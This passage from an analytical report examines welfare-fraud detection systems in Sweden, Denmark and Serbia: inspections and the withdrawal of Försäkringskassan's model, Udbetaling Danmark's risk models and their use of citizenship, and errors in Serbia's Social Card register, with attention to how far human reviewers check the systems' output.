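Two complaints can't show how common such problems are. The inspectorate ISF, which had criticised the model in 2018, reviewed a wider set of control investigations that Försäkringskassan had handled in 2024. The agency's reply, *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott* (February 2026), summarises the criticism point by point.

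ISF found shortcomings in how investigators documented their work, gave reasons for decisions and assisted the people involved. It also found that investigators paid too little attention to privacy, for example in unannounced home visits. In some cases, ISF questioned whether investigators had a legal basis for their actions and whether the investigation was objective and impartial. It also saw a risk that they would carry out criminal investigations, which are a matter for the police. Its summary has no figures for how often each problem occurred.

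The finding about documentation may be the most damaging to the agency's defence. If investigators don't record why a step was necessary or what evidence favoured the claimant, nobody can later check whether they weighed the evidence or just accepted the original suspicion, so automation bias would be practically impossible to detect.

ISF also found that dividing work between departments led to duplicated effort and sometimes delays, and that relevant documents could be missing when officials made their decisions. For some benefits, and for repayment claims, a different official from the control investigator makes the decision. This second official can catch the investigator's mistakes only if the file is complete. The agency defended separating the two roles as necessary for decisions that matter a great deal to the claimant.

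Investigators also found it hard to apply the guidance on how strong a suspicion had to be for a police report and on what counted as intent or gross negligence. ISF saw signs that some investigators reported people more often than others, so whether a parent was reported may have depended partly on who handled the case. The agency answered that it compares reporting rates between investigators and between units every year and looks into large differences.

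Försäkringskassan largely did not dispute the findings. It said that its own 2024 quality review had also found problems with documentation and with the reasons for decisions, and that it had already acted on many points in 2025. It had trained investigators in interviewing, worked on unannounced visits in personal assistance cases, and held exercises on weighing evidence. It also promised to revise its guidance on how far an investigation may go. These measures address the right problems, but the reply includes no results, so it is too early to say whether investigations have improved.

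### How the model was withdrawn

Doubts about the legality of the agency's profiling long predated the journalists' story. In 2016 a government-appointed committee on privacy described the practice as "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, in a note that Lighthouse Reports obtained only in redacted form. According to Amnesty International, the officer objected that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. The agency used the model for another five years.

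Amnesty called for an immediate end to the system on 27 November 2024, the day the investigation came out, and compared it to a witch hunt. The comparison goes too far, since staff had found mistakes for 64 percent of the people the model picked in 2017. Amnesty's objection that investigators treated the highest scorers with suspicion from the start was better founded. Amnesty had also helped review the journalists' analysis, so its statement did not independently confirm their results.

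The data protection authority IMY opened an inspection of Försäkringskassan on 19 June 2025. It asked the agency to describe its current practice by 22 August and said it would ask more precise questions about legality later. If IMY found violations, it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine. Försäkringskassan answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier, which puts the withdrawal in late July or early August.

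The agency did not attribute the decision to the inspection. It told Computer Weekly that its reasons were the EU's new AI law and the absence data from employers, and both are plausible. The timing suggests that the inspection also played a part, but there is no direct evidence for this.

When IMY closed the case in November 2025, its lawyer Måns Lysén said that any risks with the system had ceased. That is true for future applicants for this benefit, provided the agency doesn't bring the model back. But IMY did not rule on whether the agency had acted lawfully over the previous twelve years. A ruling would have mattered to anyone the agency had wrongly investigated, and it would have been useful for the agency's other risk profiles, which remained in use.

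### New data, powers and penalties

Employers' absence data could make checks of parental allowance fairer. If a parent claims the allowance for a day when the employer recorded them at work, the investigator can ask about that contradiction and the parent can respond to it, whereas a risk score gives them nothing specific to discuss. The employer's record may be wrong, so someone still has to listen to the parent's explanation.

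The agency's investigators have gained considerable powers. In a presentation of their work, Eleblad (2021) described the limits they faced at the time. They could ask for bank statements only in cases about two housing benefits, had limited ability to exchange information with other authorities, and could not cross-match the agency's own personal data for control purposes. It is unclear how the scoring of parents fitted with that last restriction, though a model that used data from only one benefit may not have counted as cross-matching.

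A law from December 2025 gave the agency wider access to information from banks and other organisations, including information about people other than the claimant. The agency can demand information about these other people from a bank or an employer only if it has reason to believe that a benefit is or could become incorrect. A contradictory record would clearly be reason enough, but it is less clear that a high score would be, since the score may be based entirely on what other people with similar characteristics have done.

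In February 2026 Försäkringskassan moved its control investigators and analysts into a new department for benefit crime. By then it had restored the number of investigators to its earlier level after a hiring freeze of several years. Försäkringskassan expects the new department, better legal tools and new technology to help it develop accurate checks that it initiates itself. ISF had suggested that it consider doing more such checks, partly because the number of tips and other signals keeps growing. The agency will therefore probably select more cases through data analysis, with or without machine learning.

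The penalties changed on 1 July 2026. The agency can now charge a fee based on the amount a person wrongly received, and it can bar people from a benefit if they gave false information knowingly or through gross negligence. It reports a case to the police only if the crime is serious or there are special reasons to report it.

This gives the human decision more weight than it had when Viseth defended it. Before the new rules, the agency's staff examined whether a person was entitled to the money, and the police and courts dealt with intent. In its June 2026 handbook, Försäkringskassan still tells investigators that they have no legal basis for gathering information just to judge whether someone acted on purpose. But under the new rules, its officials have to make that judgement before they can bar anyone. With far fewer police reports, prosecutors and judges will see fewer of the agency's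 suspicions, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how often those suspicions are justified.

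## Denmark's list of suspicious cases and the staff who work through it

Denmark still uses its models, while the Dutch and Swedish ones described so far are out of use. A flagged case in Denmark also passes through more organisations before a decision.

The system dates from a time when benefit fraud was a major political issue. In 2011 the Danish IT company KMD estimated that up to 5 percent of welfare money was lost to fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, compares this with an estimate of 0.39 percent for France and notes that some academics have criticised KMD's findings. In 2015 all the major parties backed a law that gave Udbetaling Danmark access to other authorities' databases and created a unit to search them for fraud.

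### Who runs the checks

Udbetaling Danmark has no employees of its own. According to Amnesty International, the pension company ATP supplies all its staff and IT under an agreement outside the usual procurement rules. Udbetaling Danmark says that its staff go through every case by hand, and these staff work for ATP. ATP also runs the Joint Data Unit, which merges the data and builds the models. For maternity benefits, the company NNIT develops models to ATP's specifications, though ATP can change them.

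ATP's control team investigates flags on benefits that Udbetaling Danmark pays and checks itself, such as child benefit, maternity pay and the state pension. Municipal control units investigate flags on other benefits, such as sick pay, and also check whether people live at their registered address.

Unlike municipal investigators, ATP's investigators thus review flags from a system their own employer runs. The two groups also seem to rate the flags differently. An official told Amnesty that ATP's team handled 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, of which about 1,800 came from the models. The official would have liked more cases from the models, but said the team had to take every case that neighbours and other authorities sent in. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said that the data unit's cases "more often than not" involved no fraud, and that the models seemed to have been built by people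 with no experience of casework. Loyalty to an employer may explain the difference, but the two teams also deal with different benefits, and the flags may be better for some benefits than for others.

Officials first check whether an applicant is entitled to a benefit, and later routinely follow up some cases. They use the models in a third stage, in-depth control, which starts when they have doubts about a case after payments have begun. In 2023 the agency was looking into running its algorithms when people first apply, so that fewer of them would have to repay large sums. This would help people who had made an honest mistake, but others might wait longer for their first payment, as some Swedish parents did.

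### From merged registers to a question list

Suppose Ana, the invented single mother from the beginning, lived in Denmark. The Joint Data Unit could get her address and family relationships from the population register, the size of her flat from the building register, her income from the tax authorities and details of her car from the vehicle register. It could also look up her brother, because the law covers household members as well as recipients and doesn't require anyone's consent.

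Udbetaling Danmark says the unit uses nine registers from five public authorities, along with its own case systems, and no sensitive data. Amnesty lists ten sources, one of which it describes as health data from the Danish regions. This may refer to the records of people's contact with municipalities and regions that Udbetaling Danmark says it uses as a sign of where they are, since the regions run the hospitals. If so, the unit may learn that a pensioner went to hospital in Odense in May, which suggests that the pensioner lives in Denmark, without learning the diagnosis.

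As in the pension check mentioned at the start, the software filters out most recipients and ranks the rest in a list called the *undringsliste*, or question list. The unit regularly updates the models and runs them every month.

Some of the roughly 60 models reported in 2019 were for purposes other than fraud detection. Amnesty obtained documents on four of the 60, but the authority had blacked out many of the inputs and the weight of each input.

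### The search for hidden partners

Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark can receive extra money, so some people have a reason to hide a partner. A model named "Really Single" is designed to find these people. Its known inputs include income, marital status, previous partners, how long a person has lived in the area, and the home's floor area and number of rooms. According to the Pulitzer Center story, the data unit also searches for a "presumed partner", such as someone who has shared an address or raised children with the recipient.

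The model is an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual cases. The software picks an input at random, such as the number of rooms, and splits people into two groups at a random value. It keeps splitting the groups until each person is alone, and then repeats the whole process many times. Someone with ordinary values is hard to separate from the crowd, but someone unusual ends up alone after a few splits. In the standard version of the method, the score is

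score = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the person and c is the number one would expect for a sample of that size. For a sample of 256 people, c is about 10.2. A person whom the software isolates after four splits scores 0.76, and a person who takes twelve splits scores 0.44. (The settings of the Danish model are secret, so these numbers only illustrate the method.)

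An isolation forest normally needs no examples of past fraud, so it avoids one of the problems in Rotterdam, where the model learned from the people investigators had happened to check. But the score measures only how unusual someone is. A widow who lives alone in a seven-room house after her children move out may score high even though she has no partner to hide.

Amnesty obtained a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moves the score. Inputs about housing and unusual residents had a large effect, and income also had a noticeable one. According to the model's documentation, low income helps to find people who could hardly manage on what they earn. This can reasonably suggest that someone has a hidden partner, but it also fits people who are just poor.

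An official told Amnesty that the building register contained many mistakes because owners have to report changes themselves. If someone turned two bedrooms into one and never reported it, the software would still count two.

### Ties to other countries

Udbetaling Danmark also looks for people who still draw a Danish pension or child benefit after moving abroad without reporting it. Agreements within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) make this fairly easy to check there. For other countries, the authority uses "Model Abroad", which estimates how strong a recipient's ties to a country are compared with those of other recipients. Its inputs include travel in and out of Denmark, property, bank accounts and citizenship. The Pulitzer Center story also lists whether the person or their relatives have ever emigrated and whether the person has ever been a citizen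 of another country.

The use of citizenship caused the sharpest dispute. Udbetaling Danmark told Amnesty that the model selects people only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties to another country. Ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and citizenship alone counts as a weak tie at most. Annika Jacobsen, the head of the data unit, told the journalists that the person must also live at a "suspicious address".

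This is a good reason to think that a foreign passport alone is not enough for a flag, but citizenship could still decide some cases. For example, two pensioners might both own a flat in Turkey and have few recent contacts with Danish authorities, and differ only in that one is a Danish citizen and the other Turkish. If the flat alone counts as a weak tie, but the flat plus Turkish citizenship counts as a medium one, the Turkish citizen could end up on the list and the Danish citizen could not.

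Officials justified the input by saying that foreign citizens have more reason to move home when they retire, because they often have family there. The developers had also tested the model on earlier cases and concluded that it made sense to select from the groups with medium or strong ties outside the EEA. This weakens Amnesty's argument that foreign ties have no evident connection with fraud. However, if investigators had mostly checked people with foreign ties in the past, they would have found most of the offenders among them, whatever the true pattern was.

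Amnesty suggested tax residence as a simpler and less intrusive test. That test probably wouldn't find many of the people the authority is looking for, since anyone concealing a move would presumably keep their Danish tax residence.

### Fake jobs and unusual sick leave

The third model is used to find people who invented a job to qualify for maternity pay. Its inputs resemble what an experienced caseworker might check: whether the family owns the company, whether pay rose just before the leave, and whether the parent went back to work afterwards.

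The method, naive Bayes, compares how common each trait is among known fraud cases and among other people, then multiplies the ratios as if the traits were unrelated:

odds of fraud = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

The developers had only 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016. Suppose the family owned the company in 5 of 25 cases, or 20 percent, compared with 2 percent of ordinary claims. Family ownership would then be 10 times as common among frauds. But with so few cases, the true share among frauds could easily be anywhere from 7 to 41 percent, so the ratio could be as low as 3.5 or as high as 20. The uncertainty grows as the software multiplies more of these ratios together. Amnesty rightly doubted that so small a sample could be representative. It also warned that the model might single out people on low pay if investigators had targeted them in the past, though it had no evidence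 of such targeting.

The fourth model sorts sick leave into groups with similar patterns and looks for claims that fit none of them. The authority blacked out so much of the model's documentation that little else is known about it.

### What staff see before they open a case

Municipal control units receive the models' predictions but not details of how the models work. It is unclear whether they see a score or only a list of names. They do know what to look for, because each model has one purpose. An investigator with a case from "Really Single" has to find out whether someone lives with a partner, whereas Rotterdam's income consultants had no stated suspicion to work with. But if investigators don't learn which inputs made a case unusual, they are unlikely to notice an error in one of them, such as the wrong number of rooms in the building register.

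Staff can drop a listed case without opening it. Ana's case should end at this stage, because the guidelines for ATP's investigators define cohabitation as sharing a household with someone it would be possible to marry, which rules out a brother. A caseworker who looked at the family relationship would have no reason to write to her.

The 2023 figures that Udbetaling Danmark gave Amnesty show how many cases staff dropped at this stage. "Requested" cases are the ones ATP's control team chose to receive from the data unit.

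| Check | Requested | Opened | Benefit stopped or reduced | Share of requested cases opened | Share of opened cases with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status | 412 | 292 | 135 | 71% | 46% |
| Unreported move abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 | 69% | 10% |
| Parental leave (fake jobs and income during leave) | 491 | 207 | 72 | 42% | 35% |

The shares in the last column are approximate, because staff may not finish a case in the year they open it. A slow check, such as finding out whether someone lives abroad, could look worse than it is.

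Staff dropped 564 of the 1,414 cases, or 40 percent, without opening an investigation, so they clearly didn't follow the list blindly. But their first look was more useful for some kinds of case than for others. They opened about the same share of single-status and foreign-residence cases, although the single-status cases led to a finding more than four times as often. Perhaps a file shows little about whether a pensioner has moved away, and staff have to investigate to find out.

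The authority judges its models by the share of cases that the control team considers worth opening. By that measure, the foreign-residence check (69 percent) is almost as good as the single-status check (71 percent). But if staff trusted the software too much, they would consider more cases worth opening, and the models would score higher because of the staff's poor judgement. The share of cases with a finding would be a better test.

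### How useful the flags are

Whether the low share of findings is a reason to doubt that the models work, as Amnesty thought, depends on how common the problem is. If 1 in 100 pensioners had secretly moved abroad, random checks would find one case in every hundred people checked, and a model that found ten would be ten times as good. Without a random sample, nobody outside the authority can tell how much better than chance the model is. Amnesty also wrote that the authority must ensure that false positives do not occur, but no selection method could meet that standard, including random checks and tips from neighbours.

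The savings help explain why Udbetaling Danmark continues a check that finds nothing in about 90 percent of cases. It estimated that the 36 foreign-residence decisions would prevent 9.2 million kroner in wrongful payments, or about 256,000 kroner each. For 2024 cases, the total had reached 12.5 million kroner by mid-November. These sums do not account for the burden on people whom staff investigated and cleared.

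The Pulitzer Center story gives a much larger total for 2022. The data unit selected nearly 50,000 cases, of which 4,000, or 8 percent, led to some kind of penalty. The journalists concluded that most people flagged for investigation are innocent. They may be right, but the 8 percent figure doesn't prove it, because they don't explain how many of the selected cases were investigated. Staff may have dropped a large share at first sight. The unit recovered €23.1 million that year on a budget of €3.1 million, though the budget presumably excludes municipal investigators' wages.

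Jacobsen defended the models as fairer than the alternatives. She said that anonymous tips were unreliable and that random checks burdened people whom there was no reason to suspect. In 2017, 26 percent of the cases that local officials selected for investigation came from her unit, 14 percent came from anonymous tips, and nearly half came from the local officials themselves. These shares don't show whether her unit's leads were better than the tips.

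In the data unit's 2022 survey, municipalities rated their satisfaction with the flags at between 4 and 5 out of 7 on average. Morten Bruun Jonassen, a former police officer who led Copenhagen's control team, said that the quality of the cases had not improved and that very few of those he saw involved real fraud. Only 13 percent of his team's investigations started with the data unit. He relied more on schools and social workers, who had usually met the family.

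Copenhagen may have used the registers more since then. According to figures the city gave Amnesty, register searches led to 22 cases about people's place of residence in 2022 and 80 in 2023. Other public authorities supplied far more, with 327 cases in 2022 and 329 in 2023.

### Investigating a relationship

Danish investigators often have to decide whether two people are a couple, which no record can settle, whereas a Swedish investigator could ask an employer whether a parent was at work on a certain day. The Danish guidelines say that cohabiting people share expenses and housework as married people do. They also say that there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and that people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship.

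A former head of Denmark's citizen services described a case from before Udbetaling Danmark existed. A divorced couple lived in the same building, he on the fourth floor and she on the ground floor. Their three children moved freely between the flats, the family ate together twice a week, and the parents shared an old car. The official's staff discussed at length whether this was one household. He thought it was two, and warned officials against imposing their own idea of a family.

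Human judgement and human mistakes therefore matter more here than in most of the Swedish cases. Investigators in Vejen, a municipality in Jutland, concluded from Annette Hansen's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and told her to repay 12,500 kroner. The national appeals board overturned the decision because it did not find that the two had a marriage-like relationship. Nothing suggests that a model had selected her for investigation.

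People under investigation in Copenhagen receive a letter. The template Amnesty obtained in 2023 tells them that a comparison of public registers has selected them and that the control unit will check whether they live at their registered address. It invites them to send documents such as a lease or bank statements, and says they will be able to explain themselves by phone, letter or at an interview. Rotterdam's recipients seem to have learned less about how the city selected them. But the Copenhagen letter doesn't reveal which criteria the software used, and a city official said many people phone to ask what the letter means.

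Some people may not see such letters in time, because Danish authorities normally write to a digital mailbox. Amnesty and LOKK, an organisation of women's shelters, surveyed caseworkers in 25 shelters, and 28 percent said the women there lacked the technology to apply for benefits. The law allows exemptions from digital mail, but disabled people told Amnesty these were hard to get.

Udbetaling Danmark sends letters to some pensioners who spend a lot of time with a friend, according to an official at the Dane Age Association, which represents older people. The letters ask whether the two eat together every day, help each other with chores or share money. She said the pensioners become anxious because it's hard to prove that they live alone, though a low water or electricity bill may help. One man told Amnesty that, because his wife had moved to a nursing home, his municipality had asked whether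 he was still married. They had been married for 46 years, and he had to sign a letter saying that they did not intend to separate.

These accounts show what an investigation can feel like, but it isn't clear that a model selected any of the people in them. There is a similar problem with the best-known quotation in Amnesty's research, in which a disabled man compared his situation to having a gun pointed at him. In the article for GIJN, Amnesty's researchers presented this as describing a fraud investigation. In the original report, he was describing constant monitoring by municipalities, including regular reassessments of whether disabled people still need their benefits.

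### What Amnesty's evidence supports

Amnesty's researchers worked on Denmark from May 2022 to April 2024. They began with existing studies and documents from Lighthouse Reports, then interviewed officials and recipients and sent requests for information to ministries, municipalities and Udbetaling Danmark. In January 2024 they proposed auditing the models together with the authority's data scientists, who refused within weeks. The researchers had trouble finding people willing to talk about being investigated, because many feared retaliation by the authorities.

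As a result, Amnesty could argue that the models risk discriminating but, unlike Lighthouse Reports in Sweden, couldn't measure whether they do. Amnesty often makes stronger claims than this evidence supports, for example that the models disproportionately target marginalised groups.

The evidence is strongest on citizenship. Udbetaling Danmark confirms that it uses this input, so one can debate whether it should without knowing how many foreigners the model flags. The argument about households depends much more on missing numbers. Amnesty quotes figures from a study by Liversage and Rytter (2022), who found that 3 percent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22 percent of those from Turkey and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. Suppose a model flagged people in such households three times as often as others and ignored their background. Older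 people from Pakistan would then be

(0.41 × 3 + 0.59) / (0.03 × 3 + 0.97) = 1.82 / 1.06 ≈ 1.7

times as likely to be flagged as older people from the majority. A gap of this kind is plausible, but the factor of three is invented. Nobody outside the authority knows whether living with one's grandchildren raises a pensioner's score at all.

The authority's answer that it held no demographic data is hard to accept for citizenship, because the model uses citizenship as an input. The data unit could have counted the foreign citizens on each list before overwriting the old results.

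An official said that the team tries to keep the true positive rate, the share of people with incorrect claims whom the model flags, roughly equal across groups. This is a reasonable check, but two groups can have the same rate even if the model flags people with correct claims twice as often in one of them. To calculate the rate properly, the authority would also need to know how many incorrect claims the model missed, which requires random checks. The authority said that it had used performance measures when it developed the model but had not documented them.

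Copenhagen, Aarhus, Aalborg and Ishøj told Amnesty that their investigators receive no training on bias or discrimination. ATP said that its caseworkers follow guidelines and take a course on data protection, but did not answer the question about bias. Training might make investigators more careful with an individual family, but it wouldn't show them that a list contains too many families of one kind, because they never see the people the model didn't flag.

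### The authority's replies

On 28 November 2024, two weeks after Amnesty published its report, the board of Udbetaling Danmark sent the employment minister a long rebuttal. Udbetaling Danmark accused Amnesty of knowingly basing much of its criticism on false information. The table summarises its main answers.

| Subject | Reply |
|---|---|
| Automatic decisions | Danish authorities may not stop or reduce a benefit automatically. Staff investigate each control case, hear the person and explain how to appeal. |
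| Citizenship | The data unit uses it, and it is not sensitive personal data. |
| Ethnicity and religion | The unit has no legal right to use such data and does not use them. |
| Social media | The unit takes no data from social media. |
| Location tracking | The unit does not track phones. It uses official registrations and contacts with public bodies. |
| Private detectives | The unit does not use them or work with insurance companies. |
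| Artificial intelligence | The unit uses machine learning but does not predict future behaviour, and it can explain all its calculations. |
| Proportionality | The software can rule out most people only by processing their data. |
| Supervision | Public bodies and auditors supervise the authority, and its controls follow data protection law. |

Amnesty also suspected the system of "social scoring", which EU law bans, and the authority rejected this too.

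Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Both sides can be right about social media, because the unit doesn't feed Facebook posts into its models, but Udbetaling Danmark had already told Amnesty that investigators may visit public profiles once they are working on a case. According to a disabled man in one of Amnesty's discussion groups, the private detectives in its report worked for pension insurers, so the authority was denying something Amnesty had not directly alleged.

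The reply on artificial intelligence depends on the word "future". "Really Single" estimates whether someone has a partner now, which isn't a forecast but is still a guess about something the authority doesn't know. Even if the data scientists can explain every score, that is little help to an investigator who doesn't receive the explanation.

The authority has good evidence that its staff assess the flagged cases themselves. They dropped 40 percent of the cases in the 2023 table at first sight, and the figures suggest they found nothing to change in most of those they opened. Amnesty accepts that caseworkers review the flags. Jacobsen made the same defence in 2023: "You are not guilty just because we point you out." The defence has limits, though, because the same figures show that roughly 600 people went through an investigation that had not led to a finding by the end of the year.

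The authority's reply on ethnicity is weaker, because a model can treat ethnic groups differently without any data on ethnicity, as Rotterdam's language variables showed. Its claim that citizenship is not sensitive data is stronger, since EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin but does not list citizenship. Using citizenship may still be unfair, even if the law does not classify it as sensitive.

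### Supervision and the response since 2024

Several bodies supervise Udbetaling Danmark, but none appears to examine the models. The Ministry of Employment told Amnesty that it cannot give the authority instructions and does not supervise its daily work. Officials said ATP writes the rules on data security and ethics, and Udbetaling Danmark's board has little control over them. The appeals board hears complaints about individual decisions, so it sees the cases of people who lost money but not of those whom investigators cleared. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment, which answered for the ministry in November 2024, rejected the criticism and called the supervision adequate.

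Denmark's data protection authority told Amnesty that it can intervene only after an inquiry or complaint, but few people are likely to complain about a model they have never heard of. Sweden's authority seems to take a broader view of its powers under the same EU regulation, since it opened an inspection of Försäkringskassan and cited a newspaper investigation as background.

Members of parliament have learned more than the public. Parliament's digitalisation committee held a hearing about the system in April 2023. That August, Udbetaling Danmark gave the committee a more detailed account in confidence, and the employment committee later also received it. This lets some members examine the models without helping fraudsters, but outside experts cannot check what the authority told them.

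*Denmark's Automated Welfare System Under Fire for Surveillance and Discrimination* (Werner, 2024), a post on an AI auditing company's website with an update from September 2025, reports that the Parliamentary Ombudsman opened an inquiry in June 2024 into systems such as the "Gladsaxe Model". The update is unreliable because it dates Amnesty's report to March 2024 instead of November and describes a parliamentary debate on the findings that spring, months before they were published. The Gladsaxe model was also a tool for identifying vulnerable children, not benefit fraud, and had ended in 2019. The post is therefore not good evidence that the ombudsman has reviewed Udbetaling Danmark's models.

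The November 2024 rebuttal contained no promise to change the models or stop using citizenship. It is uncertain whether the authority has since changed what data the models use or what investigators learn about a flag.

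## Serbia's Social Card and the social workers who act on its notifications

Serbia's government took Denmark as its model. In 2017 Serbia's labour minister called the Danish system "perfect" because it would let officials recognise people in need without long applications. According to Amnesty International, the two governments then worked closely on the Social Card, although the Serbian register only matches records against rules and doesn't compute a risk score.

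The National Assembly adopted the Social Card Law in February 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. By September 2023, officials in 167 cities and towns used the Social Card register. Most of its users work in Centres for Social Work, the local offices that decide on financial social assistance. This is the country's main benefit for people with almost no income. In 2023 it paid a person living alone at most 11,445 dinars (€97) a month, below the official poverty line of 12,500 dinars.

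### What the register collects and compares

The register takes its data from the Ministry of the Interior, the Tax Administration, the pension fund, the employment service and the housing records. *Serbia and Social Services*, a web page about an Amnesty statement from 2022, counts 130 categories of data, and the A 11 Initiative's *Two Years of the Social Card Law* (2024) counts around 135. Some of the data describe people who never applied for support, such as relatives and former unmarried partners. Amnesty warned that the state could in theory refuse someone support because of an ex-partner's property, even if the ex-partner no longer supports them.

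The register updates these data periodically and checks them against the conditions for social assistance. A household's income must be below the benefit itself. Its home may have no more than one room per person, its land may not exceed half a hectare, and its movable property may not be worth more than six times the basic benefit. In 2023 that last limit was

6 × 11,445 = 68,670 dinars

or about €580. An old car can be enough to exceed it.

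Notifications to social workers are colour-coded by urgency. Red is the most urgent, yellow is less urgent, and green can wait. A red notification can mean that someone may no longer qualify for assistance or that they may be entitled to more.

A notification should be easier to review than a risk score, because the social worker can see the specific problem, such as two cars or 90,000 dinars. The social worker can find out whether the cars still exist with one phone call or home visit.

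### What the social worker has to do

The passage of the law that Amnesty quotes requires only that the system prepare a notification and forward it. The Ministry of Labour, which runs the register, told Amnesty in letters that the social worker must then open an administrative procedure and find out whether the discrepancy is easy to resolve. According to the ministry, the decision is then the social worker's "autonomous responsibility".

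The ministry also wrote that the register is the authoritative source of data for that decision. A recipient who thinks a record is wrong has to get it corrected in the database it came from.

These two rules are hard to reconcile. Deciding on social assistance largely means comparing a few numbers with fixed limits. If a social worker has to accept that a family owns 90,000 dinars, and the limit is 68,670, the social worker has nothing left to decide. The ministry is right that a welfare office can't rewrite the tax records, but the social worker could call the Tax Administration, or keep paying the family until somebody has checked the figure.

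### Bogdan's bank account

Bogdan, a 32-year-old father of four in Belgrade, tried to renew his family's assistance in March 2023. The Centre told him he had too much money in his bank account. Bogdan said he didn't have one. Amnesty gives the alleged amount as 90,000 dinars in one place and 95,000 in another. Both would be over the property limit if savings count towards it.

Bogdan asked the Centre about the bank, but the staff couldn't tell him anything or trace the figure. They said it was his job to get paperwork showing that the record was wrong, which meant proving that he had no account anywhere. When Amnesty interviewed him that April, a local aid organisation was helping him get a certificate from the Tax Administration.

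The certificate might not have been enough, because the register also listed a car that Bogdan said he had sold for scrap in 2020. Many Serbian scrap dealers avoid tax by never transferring the cars they buy into their own names, so the seller remains the owner on paper. A social worker told Amnesty that before the register existed, staff who worked with very poor Roma families knew this and ignored such cars.

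Amnesty had only Bogdan's word for some of this, and it is unclear how his case ended. But another man in Belgrade, Brane, had a similar problem and obtained proof. The register showed 100,000 dinars in an account that he said did not exist. He spent several weeks going from office to office until the Tax Administration confirmed that it had made a mistake. By then he had missed the fifteen-day deadline for an appeal. (Elsewhere in its report, Amnesty writes that Brane did appeal and lost. He also had a car that he could neither use nor sell, so the two versions may concern different grounds for the refusal.)

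Brane's certificate contradicts the ministry's statements to Amnesty that it knew of no errors in the source data and that the income data were "100% accurate". It is unclear how common such errors are. In a later talk, *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, Amnesty researcher Jelena Sesar said that she and her colleagues had met at least a dozen people who lost benefits over bank accounts they did not have. Amnesty's report describes only a few such cases among its 21 interviewees, so her count may include people they met afterwards.

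Jelena, a single mother in Belgrade, had worked for four days and earned 6,000 dinars, but the register showed 150,000 dinars over three months. She brought the Centre a document confirming her account from the state body that records everyone's insured earnings, whereas the social worker in Bogdan's case had no evidence against the record. The Centre stopped her assistance anyway. According to Jelena, the staff said they couldn't do anything because "it's the computer that says it". This is the clearest failure of human review in Amnesty's report, because the social worker followed the register despite official proof that it was wrong.

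The ministry disputed another of Amnesty's cases. In February 2023, a human rights organisation sent a woman named Mirjana 20,000 dinars towards her daughter's funeral. The register listed the donation as income, and the Centre stopped her assistance. She won it back on her second appeal, in November. Sesar says the state never paid her for the months in between. The ministry said that a social worker had made the mistake and that the data could not have been wrong. Amnesty, which had read the whole file, stood by its account. Even on the ministry's version, a person reviewed the case and got it wrong.

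### Scrap collectors in Kraljevo

The records in these cases were wrong or misclassified, but in Kraljevo, a city in central Serbia, the register caused as much trouble by recording income that people had earned. Staff at the local Centre told Amnesty that over a hundred families in one informal settlement lost their assistance in the first months of the new law. Most people there live by collecting and selling bottles, cardboard and metal, and the register had recorded their earnings.

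Katarina, a 40-year-old mother, lost 24,000 dinars a month because her husband had made about 15,000 dinars from scrap metal. Her two teenage sons needed four full days to collect and crush enough glass to earn 1,000 dinars. Amnesty dates her loss to May 2023 but interviewed her in April 2023, so she probably lost the money in May 2022.

She later received assistance again, but a document from the Centre shows that it based her payments from November 2022 to July 2023 on the family's earnings in November alone. Suppose a family would get 24,000 dinars a month with no income, and the Centre deducts whatever the family earns. The family sells scrap for 15,000 dinars in November and nothing in the following eight months. With a fixed deduction, it would receive

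9 × (24,000 − 15,000) = 81,000 dinars

in nine months. If the Centre adjusted the payment every month, the family would receive

9,000 + 8 × 24,000 = 201,000 dinars.

The family would lose 120,000 dinars because of the eight months in which it earned nothing. (The figures are simplified, and Katarina's family did earn something in other months.) The register is updated regularly, so the state may well have had the data to avoid this.

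The income limits date from 2011, before the register existed. Social workers used to disregard small, irregular earnings that didn't change how poor a family was, and the limits were so low that many families could live with them only because staff did not enforce them strictly. The ministry could reasonably say that this was never fair, because whether a family kept its benefit depended on how lenient its social worker was. Other countries usually exempt small or irregular earnings in the rules themselves, and Amnesty recommended that Serbia consider something similar.

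Counting some kinds of income may be illegal. The A 11 Initiative's *A System Adverse to the Poor* (2025) has a chapter on what it calls the unlawful inclusion of income from seasonal work.

Records of scrap sales can also be implausible. The A 11 Initiative, which gives benefit recipients free legal help, found a collector in Belgrade whose recorded income implied that he had gathered and sold 22 tonnes of cardboard in a month, or more than 700 kilograms a day. A social worker could see without leaving the office that something was wrong. Perhaps a dealer had recorded several people's sales under one name.

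### Why social workers followed the register

Most of the recipients Amnesty interviewed said that social workers blamed the "new system" for the decision. The social workers often said they could do nothing because the system in Belgrade had decided.

Amnesty attributed this partly to automation bias and criticised the ministry for not training staff to resist it. But the social workers it spoke to mostly gave other reasons. Some said the software did not let them override a notification. Others said they could but were afraid to, because the ministry could now see everything they did and might punish them for using their own judgement. Staff at one Centre felt watched and micromanaged. Amnesty also found that some social workers looked into a case, established that the data were wrong, and followed the data anyway.

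Training about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, would do little for these social workers because they already know that the record is wrong. They would need a button to reject a record and an assurance that nobody would discipline them for using it. But Amnesty interviewed only four social workers, so it is uncertain how common any of these reasons were.

It is also uncertain whether staff were technically able to override the register. Dinko, a father of five in Belgrade, lost his family's assistance because of two cars his father had sold for scrap years earlier. An aid organisation helped him collect papers from the municipality and the police, and the Centre accepted them and restored the payments. Either staff could override a notification, or the papers had first led to a correction in the original database.

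The ministry told Amnesty that social workers had full autonomy. It also denied that the register involved any automation, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the software gathers records and sends out alerts by itself. The ministry added that social workers didn't need to know how the system works to do their job. They may not need to understand the programming, but a social worker who doesn't know where a figure comes from can't tell Bogdan which office to visit, let alone judge whether he is right.

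### Time, staffing and home visits

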